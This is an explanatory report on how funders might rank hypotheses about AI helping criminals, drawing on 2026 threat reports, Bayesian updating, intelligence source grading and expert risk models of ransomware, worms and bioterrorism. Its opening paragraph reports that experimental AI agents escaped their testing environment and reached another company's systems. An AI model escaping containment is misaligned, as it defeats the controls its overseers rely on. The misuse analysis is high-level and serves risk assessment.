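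The framework's method of selecting tests is still useful, but its 2025 scores are out of date, and a funder who relied on them would badly underestimate the plausibility of most hypotheses about hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit vulnerabilities at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and got into parts of the systems of the AI development platform Hugging Face (Khaama Press, *Autonomous Cyberattacks*).

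### What the 2026 threat reports add

Threat reports from 2026 contain much better evidence of successful use, and a little evidence about uplift. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that Google had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Google may have stopped the planned mass attack in time, so this is strong evidence of capability and attempted use, but not of a successful attack. Google didn't think the attacker had used Gemini, according to a Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Google would therefore have missed the case if it had checked only Gemini's usage logs.

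On 16 November, Google reported finding an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, which used several AI models to examine software updates, identify flaws, write attack code and run it, without human direction at any of those stages. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google did not claim that whole intrusions were autonomous, and that automated tools can leave recognisable traffic that makes them easier to detect. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers weren't necessarily using new methods, but were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. This supports hypotheses that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks much more than hypotheses that it gives attackers new methods.

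Anthropic's data come closer to showing a trend. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

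Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so fuller investigations in the second half could have changed the mix. The score is also not a probability of success. They add its components instead of multiplying them, so an account can score highly without any known victim. The study is best read as evidence that attempted use is moving from preparation towards work inside victims' networks, though such work started from a low base. While 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, only 6.5% used it to move from one system to another inside a network.

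The strongest public cases of successful use are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). In one, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth but has no comparison group. Its claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgement about the baseline.

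That judgement is fairly convincing for a lone hacker with many victims. It is less convincing for established gangs, because Anthropic notes that criminals were already searching the internet for ways into systems and selling stolen data before AI. Speed doesn't prove uplift either, because attackers can already move quickly by using public exploits. In another campaign that Help Net Security describes, a working public exploit appeared one day after the software's developer released a patch, and the attackers adapted it. The baseline for a hypothesis about speed should therefore be an attacker with access to public exploits.

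Evidence on biology is thinner. WDBO, an American radio station, highlights a case from Anthropic's September report in which someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. The request is a worrying sign of intent, but it does not show whether Claude's help would have made any difference.

### How far a signal should move a probability

How much a signal should change a hypothesis's plausibility depends on how much more likely the signal is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a funder gives the invoice fraud hypothesis a probability of 0.20. Police then report that a first-time fraudster using a chatbot has tricked clerks at several companies in a week. The funder thinks such a report had a 30% chance of appearing this year if chatbots double beginners' success, and a 10% chance if they don't, since some beginners get lucky. By these estimates, the report is three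 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

- The odds before the report are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
- The odds after it are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.
- Converted back to a probability, this is 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.43.

If the police then publish a second report on the same case, the probability should stay at 0.43, because the second report would probably have appeared whether or not the hypothesis is true. Treating it as independent evidence would multiply the odds by three again and raise the probability to 0.69. A new case from the same police force would justify raising the odds, but perhaps by less than a factor of three if the force had started looking for such cases.

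Reports of attempted use should change the probability of a hypothesis much less. Fraudsters would try chatbots whether or not the chatbots worked well, so news that an AI company had banned some accounts for writing fake supplier emails might be 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 80% likely if it is false. That would raise a probability of 0.20 only to 0.22.

A lack of reports is evidence against a hypothesis, though usually weak evidence. Suppose a year passes with no report, and the funder thinks there was a 30% chance that someone would have noticed the uplift if it were real. The chance of seeing no report was then 70% if the hypothesis is true and 100% if it is false, assuming no false alarms. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, and the probability falls from 0.20 to 0.15. With a 10% chance of a false alarm, as in the police example, the probability falls to 0.16 instead.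 If the chance of noticing real uplift were 90%, a year without reports would reduce the probability from 0.20 to about 0.02, again assuming no false alarms.

Researchers need to estimate how likely incident reports would be to reveal AI uplift if it existed before they treat a lack of reports as reassuring. That chance may be high for common crimes with identifiable victims. For biological weapons it is probably very low in any given year, because few people try to make them, those who do are secretive, and an AI system could make success much more likely without anyone succeeding that year.

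All of these percentages are guesses, and people are tempted to exaggerate the ratio when a case is vivid. A funder can reduce this problem by writing down in advance which reports would count as evidence and how likely each would be under both possibilities.

### Biases in the evidence

Known cases probably over-represent careless attackers and commercial chatbots. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report exposed the address of his own server. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no logs with an AI company. This bias matters when the hypothesis is about skilled actors or open-weight models.

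Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how common such misuse is. A company may have commercial reasons to look vigilant and make its models seem powerful, but also to avoid embarrassment. WDBO notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it released the report.

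The wording of threat reports is a poor guide to trends. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* said that attackers were no longer using AI just for productivity gains. The February 2026 edition emphasised productivity gains again, and the May edition described use on an "industrial" scale. These statements can all be true, but a funder should revise its estimates based on the cases reported, not the language used to characterise them.

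Intelligence agencies may have the best evidence of intent, but they often publish only their conclusions, so outsiders can't tell whether a conclusion rests on an intercepted plan or on public news stories. A funder with official contacts can ask a narrow question, such as whether the secret evidence makes a particular hypothesis more or less likely, and by roughly what factor. An agency may be able to answer that without revealing a source. Official lists of priorities can't replace such an answer, because they reflect what a government cares about more than what attackers can do.

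Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm each other but go back to one source. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources among the ways the company finds cases, so an Anthropic report may partly repeat someone else's discovery. Anthropic also shared some results from its study of 832 accounts for Verizon's 2026 data breach report, so treating those results and the study as two sources counts the same accounts twice. Researchers can avoid this by tracing each report back to the original observation and updating once for each observation.

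### Source grades and words for probability

Intelligence agencies have procedures for some of these problems. Under the Admiralty system, which NATO countries use, an analyst gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for sources the analyst cannot judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other, independent sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information the analyst cannot judge. Rating the two separately is useful because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour. Requiring independent confirmation for a 1 also guards against circular reporting, if the analyst checks where the reports came from.

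A grade measures whether a report is true, but not how much it bears on the hypothesis, so a funder needs to judge both. For example, an A1 report that a gang used a chatbot to write fake invoices is still only evidence of attempted use. A low grade should move the likelihood ratio towards 1, because an unreliable source might have produced the same report whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Agencies also standardise the words they use for probability. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly unlikely" means roughly 10% to 20%, "unlikely" 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "likely" 55% to 75%. The American intelligence community's standard defines "unlikely" as 20% to 45%. The police report in the example would raise the probability of the invoice fraud hypothesis to 0.43, moving it from "highly unlikely" to a "realistic possibility" on the British scale,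 though it would still be "unlikely" on the American one.

A funder who reads assessments from both countries should therefore convert each probability phrase using the scale of the country that issued it, and keep the whole range. If a hypothesis would rank near the top at 45% but near the bottom at 20%, "unlikely" isn't precise enough to rank it, and it is worth asking the analysts for a number.

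## Estimating impact with risk models and expert judgement

A hypothesis can be almost certainly true and still not matter much. A funder therefore also needs to estimate its impact, meaning the extra harm that would follow each year if it were true and nobody did anything about it. The standard way to do this is to multiply four factors:

*yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success*

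The funder works this out for a world without the AI system and for a world with it, and takes the difference as the impact.

In an invented example, 200 criminal groups use ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays. Each group attacks five companies a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success does £0.5 million of damage. That makes 20 successes and £10 million of harm a year. With a new AI system, 240 groups attack six companies each and 3% of the attacks succeed. That makes about 43 successes and £21.6 million of harm a year, so the system's impact is an extra £11.6 million of harm a year.

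| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 | 1.2 | 24% |
| Attempts per group | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 24% |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 53% |
| Damage per success | £0.5m | £0.5m | 1.0 | 0% |
| Yearly harm | £10m | £21.6m | 2.16 | |

The last column uses a method from Murray and colleagues at SaferAI. Because the factors multiply, the method divides the logarithm of each factor's ratio by the logarithm of the overall ratio. For the probability of success, this is ln 1.5 / ln 2.16, or 53%, so this factor contributes most.

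An uplift study would miss much of this increase, because it can measure whether AI raises the success rate, and perhaps whether AI saves enough time for extra attempts, but not how many more criminals would take up ransomware. A funder who knew only that the success rate had risen from 2% to 3% would put the impact at £5 million, less than half the full increase. Dismissing the hypothesis because the success rate had not doubled would also be a mistake, since the yearly harm more than doubled.

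### How experts supply the numbers

SaferAI takes its baseline figures from past cases and from data published by police, government agencies and security companies. These sources often disagree. Attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks, so the success rate is especially hard to estimate from records.

A specialist reviewed each of SaferAI's baseline models. Murray and colleagues tested this process by sending one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and smaller errors may be harder to spot. The researchers also acknowledge that experts who see a finished model may adjust their views towards it.

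The probability of success is usually the most complicated factor, so SaferAI splits it into a probability for each step an attacker has to complete, assuming the previous steps succeeded. In the ransomware example, a group might have a 40% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 25% chance of spreading through it, then a 20% chance of locking enough files to do serious damage. Multiplying these gives an overall probability of 2% (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2). If AI raises only the first probability, from 40% to 60%, the overall probability rises to 3%.

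Adding steps to the model doesn't always improve the estimate. Experts may each imagine a different way of carrying out a narrow step, and the model may leave out routes that they would have allowed for in a single overall estimate. Each extra step also gives the experts more questions to answer.

Records can't show how a future AI system would change these factors, so the team has to ask experts. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate:

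1. Each expert studies the evidence alone. For every factor, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two. They also write down their reasons.
2. The experts compare their estimates and discuss the differences. In SaferAI's study, superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting events) ran the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning.
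3. Each expert, again working alone, gives a second set of estimates.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

Letting experts choose their own limits, and then say how confident they are in them, is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

SaferAI also tied its questions to benchmarks. For example, it might ask an expert how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if a particular hacking challenge were the hardest one the group's AI system could reliably solve. The team asked about five challenges of increasing difficulty for each factor. When a new model comes out, anyone can use its benchmark score to find the implied risk without consulting the experts again.

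The process is slow, and one model can take up to a month of part-time work. The ransomware model that SaferAI gave to experts has ten factors, so each expert had to provide 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then reconsider them. Only nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached agreed to take part. The team saved some effort by not asking about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, since AI can't raise that success rate much.

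A funder with sixty hypotheses can't run a full elicitation for all of them. It makes more sense for an analyst to roughly estimate the impact of each one first, and to reserve full elicitation for those that could plausibly end up either near the top of the list or well below it.

### Combining the ranges

Multiplying best guesses can give a badly misleading answer when the ranges are lopsided. Suppose an expert thinks that the average successful attack most likely does £0.5 million of damage, but that the figure could be anywhere from £0.1 million to £5 million. For quantities like this, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean gives the best guess four times the weight of each limit:

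(£0.1m + 4 × £0.5m + £5m) / 6 = £1.18m

Using this mean instead of the expert's best guess raises the estimated impact in the example from £11.6 million to about £27 million.

Usually, all the factors are uncertain, and researchers combine them with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from its range, with values near the best guess more likely, and multiplies the values together. One draw might be 210 groups, seven attempts, a 1.5% success rate and £0.9 million of harm per success, which gives £19.8 million. The computer repeats this thousands of times. Researchers can then calculate the average harm and how often the harm exceeds a given amount, such as £100 million.

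SaferAI takes all the values in each draw from the same expert. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect a high success rate. Mixing values from different experts would lose that correlation and make the total look more certain than it is.

### What SaferAI found

The nine human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hacking challenges got harder. The number of attackers and the damage they do are also the factors that an uplift study is least able to measure.

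Some of the estimates look careless. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, while another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts should generally have given wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, but Murray and colleagues found that some were much more consistent about this than others. In a group of nine, one person's mistake can noticeably change the result.

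For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five cybersecurity experts. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be ten or more times higher than the simulated one. A funder should therefore avoid comparing a human estimate for one hypothesis with a simulated estimate for another, because the method alone could explain a tenfold difference.

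AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. However, neither of the study's benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people, so that result depends on the simulated experts' guesses about what hacking skill implies for phishing.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. According to the simulated experts, current AI might mislead or slow down these attackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which can reduce the mean by itself. In the invented example, if the range for damage shrank to £0.3–0.9 million around the same best guess, the mean would fall from £1.18 million to £0.53 million. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, and a funder should not drop a hypothesis because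 of them.

The factor that contributed most to the increase in risk varied, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts predicted that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit how many more attacks each group could make.

The researchers also examined how much the estimate of total risk would change if they knew one factor exactly. All four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty. A funder who knew the success rate exactly would therefore still be quite unsure of the impact.

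Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help with relative questions, such as which risks to prioritise. This seems a little optimistic for comparisons across their nine scenarios, because the simulated experts may make larger errors in some than in others. A tenfold difference between two hypotheses that the same people assessed in the same way is probably informative, but a twofold difference is not. The figures for current AI are also for the systems of October 2025, so the team's higher estimates for AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks may now be a better guide.

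### From test results to expected deaths

Biological attacks are harder to model because there are few past cases. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts also think uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on know-how make it harder to measure uplift and set a credible baseline.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, nevertheless estimates what a worrying trial result would imply for one scenario. In this scenario, up to five people, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model covers about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates, 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science or technology, and 200 million others. For each group, Righetti estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those could carry out the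 rest of the plan without being stopped, and how many would try each year. He then estimates the chance that an attack would start an epidemic and the number of deaths if it did.

Righetti supposes that one trial finds AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from about 1% to 11%, and that a second finds AI enables them to write an attack plan that expert judges rate as satisfactory. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If each life is valued at $8.75 million, as American officials do, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to a loss of about $100 billion a year, a figure a funder can use to compare this hypothesis with one about fraud.

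The model can also help decide whom to test. In Righetti's central estimates, the biologists account for roughly three-quarters of the risk without AI, because they are much more capable and more likely to try. But the science graduates account for about two-thirds of the risk that AI adds. This supports testing people with some scientific education, if the assumptions about who would try are roughly right.

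The estimated death toll depends heavily on those assumptions. Righetti assumes that better odds of success would double the share of graduates who try to make a virus, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if he raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 if he raises only the share who try, to one per million. They exceed 100,000 if he raises both.

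The final estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths is 146 to 35,000 without AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it, so the two ranges overlap substantially. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model for about $8,000 in total. Some of their ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

Righetti reports that the reviewers' medians were similar to his own. This is weaker support than it seems, partly because they had read a draft of his reasoning before giving their estimates, and partly because they agreed with him less about the effect of AI than about the overall level of risk. The specialists' median for expected deaths rose by 2,000, from 5,000 to 7,000, which is only a sixth of Righetti's increase of 12,000. Subtracting one median from another is a crude way to calculate the increase, but a funder needs the increase to estimate impact.

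Righetti also checked his estimate for a more dangerous scenario, in which AI helps people find a new virus as well. He expects about 52,000 deaths a year in that scenario, a figure he describes as roughly similar to the responses in a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents had not seen his estimates, so their agreement is somewhat better evidence.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, use a similar approach for malware that spreads by itself and destroys or locks data. They argue that the main bottleneck is developing "elite exploits", which can take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. The best evidence is from 2017, when someone leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which may be the most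 expensive cyberattacks in history.

Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and the researchers recommend treating the figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. That precision may still be enough to rank this hypothesis far above one about a crime that costs millions.

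### How good are the experts?

It makes sense for these surveys to focus on what would happen *if* AI reached a certain level of ability, because experts seem to be much worse at predicting *when* it will. In the survey on worms, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026, the median expert expected AI to enable hackers to develop elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Then, in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved dramatically better at developing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. They don't think AI has passed their threshold yet, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would pass. If it would, the median expert's forecast was off by about five years, only months after it was made.

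Experts have erred in both directions, so raising all their estimates to allow for past caution would be a mistake. The experts on worms underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the panel that made predictions before the 2025 laboratory trial overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI.

Forecasts of rare attacks are harder to check than either of these. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50%. We can learn little about their accuracy from one such forecast, because 50% is equally compatible with an attack and with no attack. Very low probabilities are even harder to check. If the yearly risk of a lone-wolf epidemic is 0.15%, the chance of none in ten years is 98.5%. If the yearly risk is 1.0%, that chance is still 90.4%, so ten years without one would barely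 help us decide between the two estimates.

SaferAI hopes to get better feedback by using its models to predict the results of uplift studies and publishing the predictions in advance. That would test its estimates of how much AI helps attackers with a task, but not of how many attackers there are.

### Rare catastrophes and changing behaviour

A risk model can also miss rare but enormous losses. Suppose that one successful ransomware attack in a thousand spreads out of control and does £500 million of damage. This adds £0.5 million to the expected damage of each success, doubling the original figure. With 43 successes a year, such an attack would happen about once every 23 years, so a decade of records would probably not include one.

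Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the risk from extreme attacks, because their experts give ranges for the average damage, not for the worst single attack, and because people find extreme cases hard to judge intuitively. They recommend modelling such cases separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

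Past losses can be a poor guide to the worst case. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. But an accidental kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's designers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think either worm could have cost around $100 billion with modest changes to its code.

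Another problem is that SaferAI's model doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues point out that more people would probably try if attacks worked more often. In the invented example, if the higher success rate attracted 400 groups instead of 240, the impact would be £26 million instead of £11.6 million. However, some of the new groups might have given up another crime to do this, and the harm they would have done anyway should not count towards the impact.

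Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and lock its victims' files, but now it increasingly only steals them. A risk model that treated locking files as a necessary step would count these attacks as failures even when the victims paid.

Defenders adapt too. If companies in the example improved security enough to bring the success rate back down to 2%, the impact would be only £4.4 million. SaferAI left new defences out of its models because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Leaving them out is reasonable for a funder who wants to know the harm if nobody responds, but it makes the estimate a poor prediction of what will happen.

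Doubts about applying this kind of risk assessment to terrorism are much older than current worries about AI. Righetti cites a long debate that includes a 2008 US National Academies report on the government's bioterrorism risk assessment. His practical advice, drawn from this debate, is to keep models simple, describe the threat in words as well as numbers, and include experts with a representative range of opinions.

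### Why use numbers at all?

Murray and colleagues reply that stating numbers lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. A claim that AI would "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to disprove. But if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, its makers know they need to revise it.

This is a good argument for writing estimates down, though it doesn't show that they are accurate. In the survey on worms, for example, the researchers, experts and superforecasters roughly agreed about the size of the risk, but disagreed substantially about how willing states are to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are. An overall rating of "high risk" would have hidden both disagreements.

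Finding the source of a disagreement can also show a funder what kind of evidence to look for. Suppose two advisers estimate the impact of the ransomware hypothesis at £3 million and £30 million. They agree about the success rate and the damage per attack, but one expects far more new groups to take up ransomware. An uplift study would do little to settle this, and the funder would do better to ask the police who is taking up ransomware.

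## Policy priorities and the decisions a study could change

A plausible hypothesis about a serious harm can still be the wrong one for a particular organisation to test. Another agency may be responsible for the harm, or the decision the study was meant to inform may be made before the results arrive. Policy priorities, meaning the harms and questions that ministers, regulators or company managers have decided matter most, can therefore serve as a filter, a weight or a deadline in a ranking.

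### Filters, weights and deadlines

The organisation filters out every hypothesis about a harm outside its remit. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the UK government announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would presumably now turn down a hypothesis that chatbots help employers write job adverts that covertly put off older applicants, however plausible the hypothesis or serious the harm.

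A weight makes some harms count for more without excluding any. Suppose one hypothesis, if true, means an extra £20 million a year lost to romance scams, and another means an extra £30 million a year lost to criminals who impersonate chief executives. A funder might count each pound lost by a private individual twice, because companies can absorb losses more easily. The romance scams would then count as £40 million and rank higher. A consumer protection agency that used a strict filter instead would remove the impersonation hypothesis altogether.

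A weight should cover only what the impact estimate leaves out. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), by researchers from the AI Security Institute, tested how much AI models would help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The researchers chose these crimes for their real-world prevalence and impact. Those criteria make sense for a team without a separate estimate of harm. But a funder who has already multiplied the number of attacks by the damage from each would count prevalence and impact twice by adding a weight for common or damaging crimes.

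A study is useful only if it finishes before the decision it is meant to inform. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, wants the group's members to agree on AI safety. The leaders' summit is in November 2027. A laboratory trial that started in December 2026 and took as long as the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would probably miss that date, but an online persuasion experiment could finish in time. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Only evidence that already exists can influence those details.

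A study that misses its deadline can still be useful, because many decisions recur. Companies release new models several times a year and governments pass a budget every year, so a late result may inform the next round if it is still current. But nobody can reliably recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a study of whether to release one must finish before the release.

### Where the priorities come from

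The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025) gives three criteria for choosing research areas. The institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and solutions that a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver. The first criterion overlaps with impact. The second is probably the most useful for choosing uplift studies, because it counts against studying serious crimes that people can commit just as easily with older tools.

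These criteria led to six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can serve good or harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The agenda also includes plans for uplift studies. In one, people with little hacking skill would attempt cyber tasks with either AI or the internet alone.

By late 2026, ministers were paying more attention to AI systems that act without human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for the institute, £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative and £40 million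 for a unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control. Spending is a better guide to priorities than speeches, because it means giving up something else. But much of this money is for defences and for incidents without a malicious user, so it doesn't necessarily indicate demand for uplift studies.

The institute's choices also depend on people outside Britain, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A funder planning to study an unreleased model should therefore treat access as uncertain, even when the hypothesis matches the institute's priorities.

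For fraud and other ordinary crime, the priorities come mostly from the criminal misuse team that the institute set up with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, in February 2025. The team's first announced focus included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. According to the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the team consults police and national security officials to work out how criminals might use AI, then looks for "critical stages" where AI could make a crime more successful. In July 2025 the institute was still advertising for someone to lead this work, but by February 2026 it had published the fraud study. The team's standing with ministers since then is harder to judge. Burnham's announcement of 30 November covers cyberattacks at length but doesn't mention fraud.

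The Home Office has also commissioned its own research. The UK government's *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI*, published in October 2025, describes reports on how criminals could use four kinds of product:

- image and video generators, including "nudification" apps
- chatbots
- voice cloners
- data analysis tools, which can pick out potential victims in large datasets.

The Home Office wanted to start from the products instead of waiting to observe crimes. This partly corrects for the bias towards existing misuse in Google DeepMind's method of choosing cyber tests. But the four categories are not a ranking, and an account of the market from 2025 is already out of date. The analysts also write a monthly newsletter on new products for more than 350 people in policing and law enforcement. The newsletter would be a better source for a funder who can get it.

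The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a shorter list. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CSET notes that they must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk they identify, they must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). These scenarios could be a good source of hypotheses if companies publish them in enough detail. Fraud isn't one of the four, although a company could identify it as an additional risk.

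AI developers express their own priorities as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has promised to add safeguards or hold back a model. The EU code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits companies to adopting and updating a framework for managing risks. Thresholds are useful for choosing studies because the company has already said what it would do if a model reached one. OpenAI, for example, has promised to track whether its models give novices meaningful extra help towards biological threats, which is almost an uplift hypothesis.

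The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed hearings on AI safety. The evidence showed that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Before paying for a study, a funder should ask the company which result would count as crossing its threshold, because "meaningful" help could be a 20% improvement or a fivefold one.

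These lists overlap a lot, especially on weapons and hacking, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because some lists draw on others. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is an international list of research priorities based partly on earlier documents by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre used the EU code's four risks as examples when it reviewed safety benchmarks. Counting each list as separate support for prioritising biology would be another case of circular reporting.

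### How intelligence services rank their questions

Intelligence services have a similar problem, since ministers want to know far more than agencies can find out. For many years, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee drew up a ranked list of requirements each year, which ministers approved. In the United States, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework ranks topics separately for different countries and groups, so weapons development might be a high priority for one country and a low one for another.

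The process goes roughly as follows:

1. Policymakers say what they need to know, and officials merge overlapping questions and rank them.
2. Analysts check whether existing reports already answer a question.
3. They divide what remains into things that someone could observe. "Is this group planning a biological attack?" might become questions about whom it has recruited and what equipment it has bought.
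4. Managers give each question to the agency best placed to answer it, and revise the list as answers arrive or policymakers' needs change.

Military planners also link their most important questions to particular decisions by a commander, and record the latest time an answer would still be useful.

Researchers can copy most of this. Checking existing evidence first is much cheaper than running a trial, and recording the last date on which a result would be useful would show early that some studies would finish too late. The American practice of ranking each topic by actor also suits uplift hypotheses, because a government may care much more about fraud by organised gangs than about fraud by beginners.

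The rankings themselves transfer less well. A high rank means that ministers want an answer, but an experiment may not be able to provide it. If they most want to know whether a particular terrorist group is using chatbots, an agency should investigate, because a laboratory study of volunteers can't answer that question. Agencies can also move analysts to a new subject within days, whereas a trial that has recruited its participants is committed to one question for months. Funders should therefore give less weight to priorities that may last only a few weeks.

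### Linking each hypothesis to a decision

General statements of priority are rarely precise enough to rank hypotheses. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair in September that the government's "overriding priority" was the British people's safety and security, and that it was considering the full range of interventions. Almost any uplift hypothesis fits that description. It is more useful to ask four questions about each one:

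1. Who would decide?
2. Between which options?
3. By when?
4. Which result would change the choice?

Suppose the hypothesis is that chatbots at least double beginners' success at invoice fraud, and a bank regulator must decide by September 2027 whether to make banks hold the first payment to a supplier's new account for 24 hours. The delay would inconvenience honest businesses, so the regulator would impose it only if this kind of fraud were about to become much more common. It agrees in advance that a doubling would be enough. If researchers can run the simulated inbox study by July, the result could change the regulator's decision.

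The regulator might instead admit that it will impose the delay whatever the study finds, because losses are already too high. The study then has no value for this decision. Asking the regulator before the study starts, and getting the answer in writing, is important because people who dislike a result can usually find a reason to discount it.

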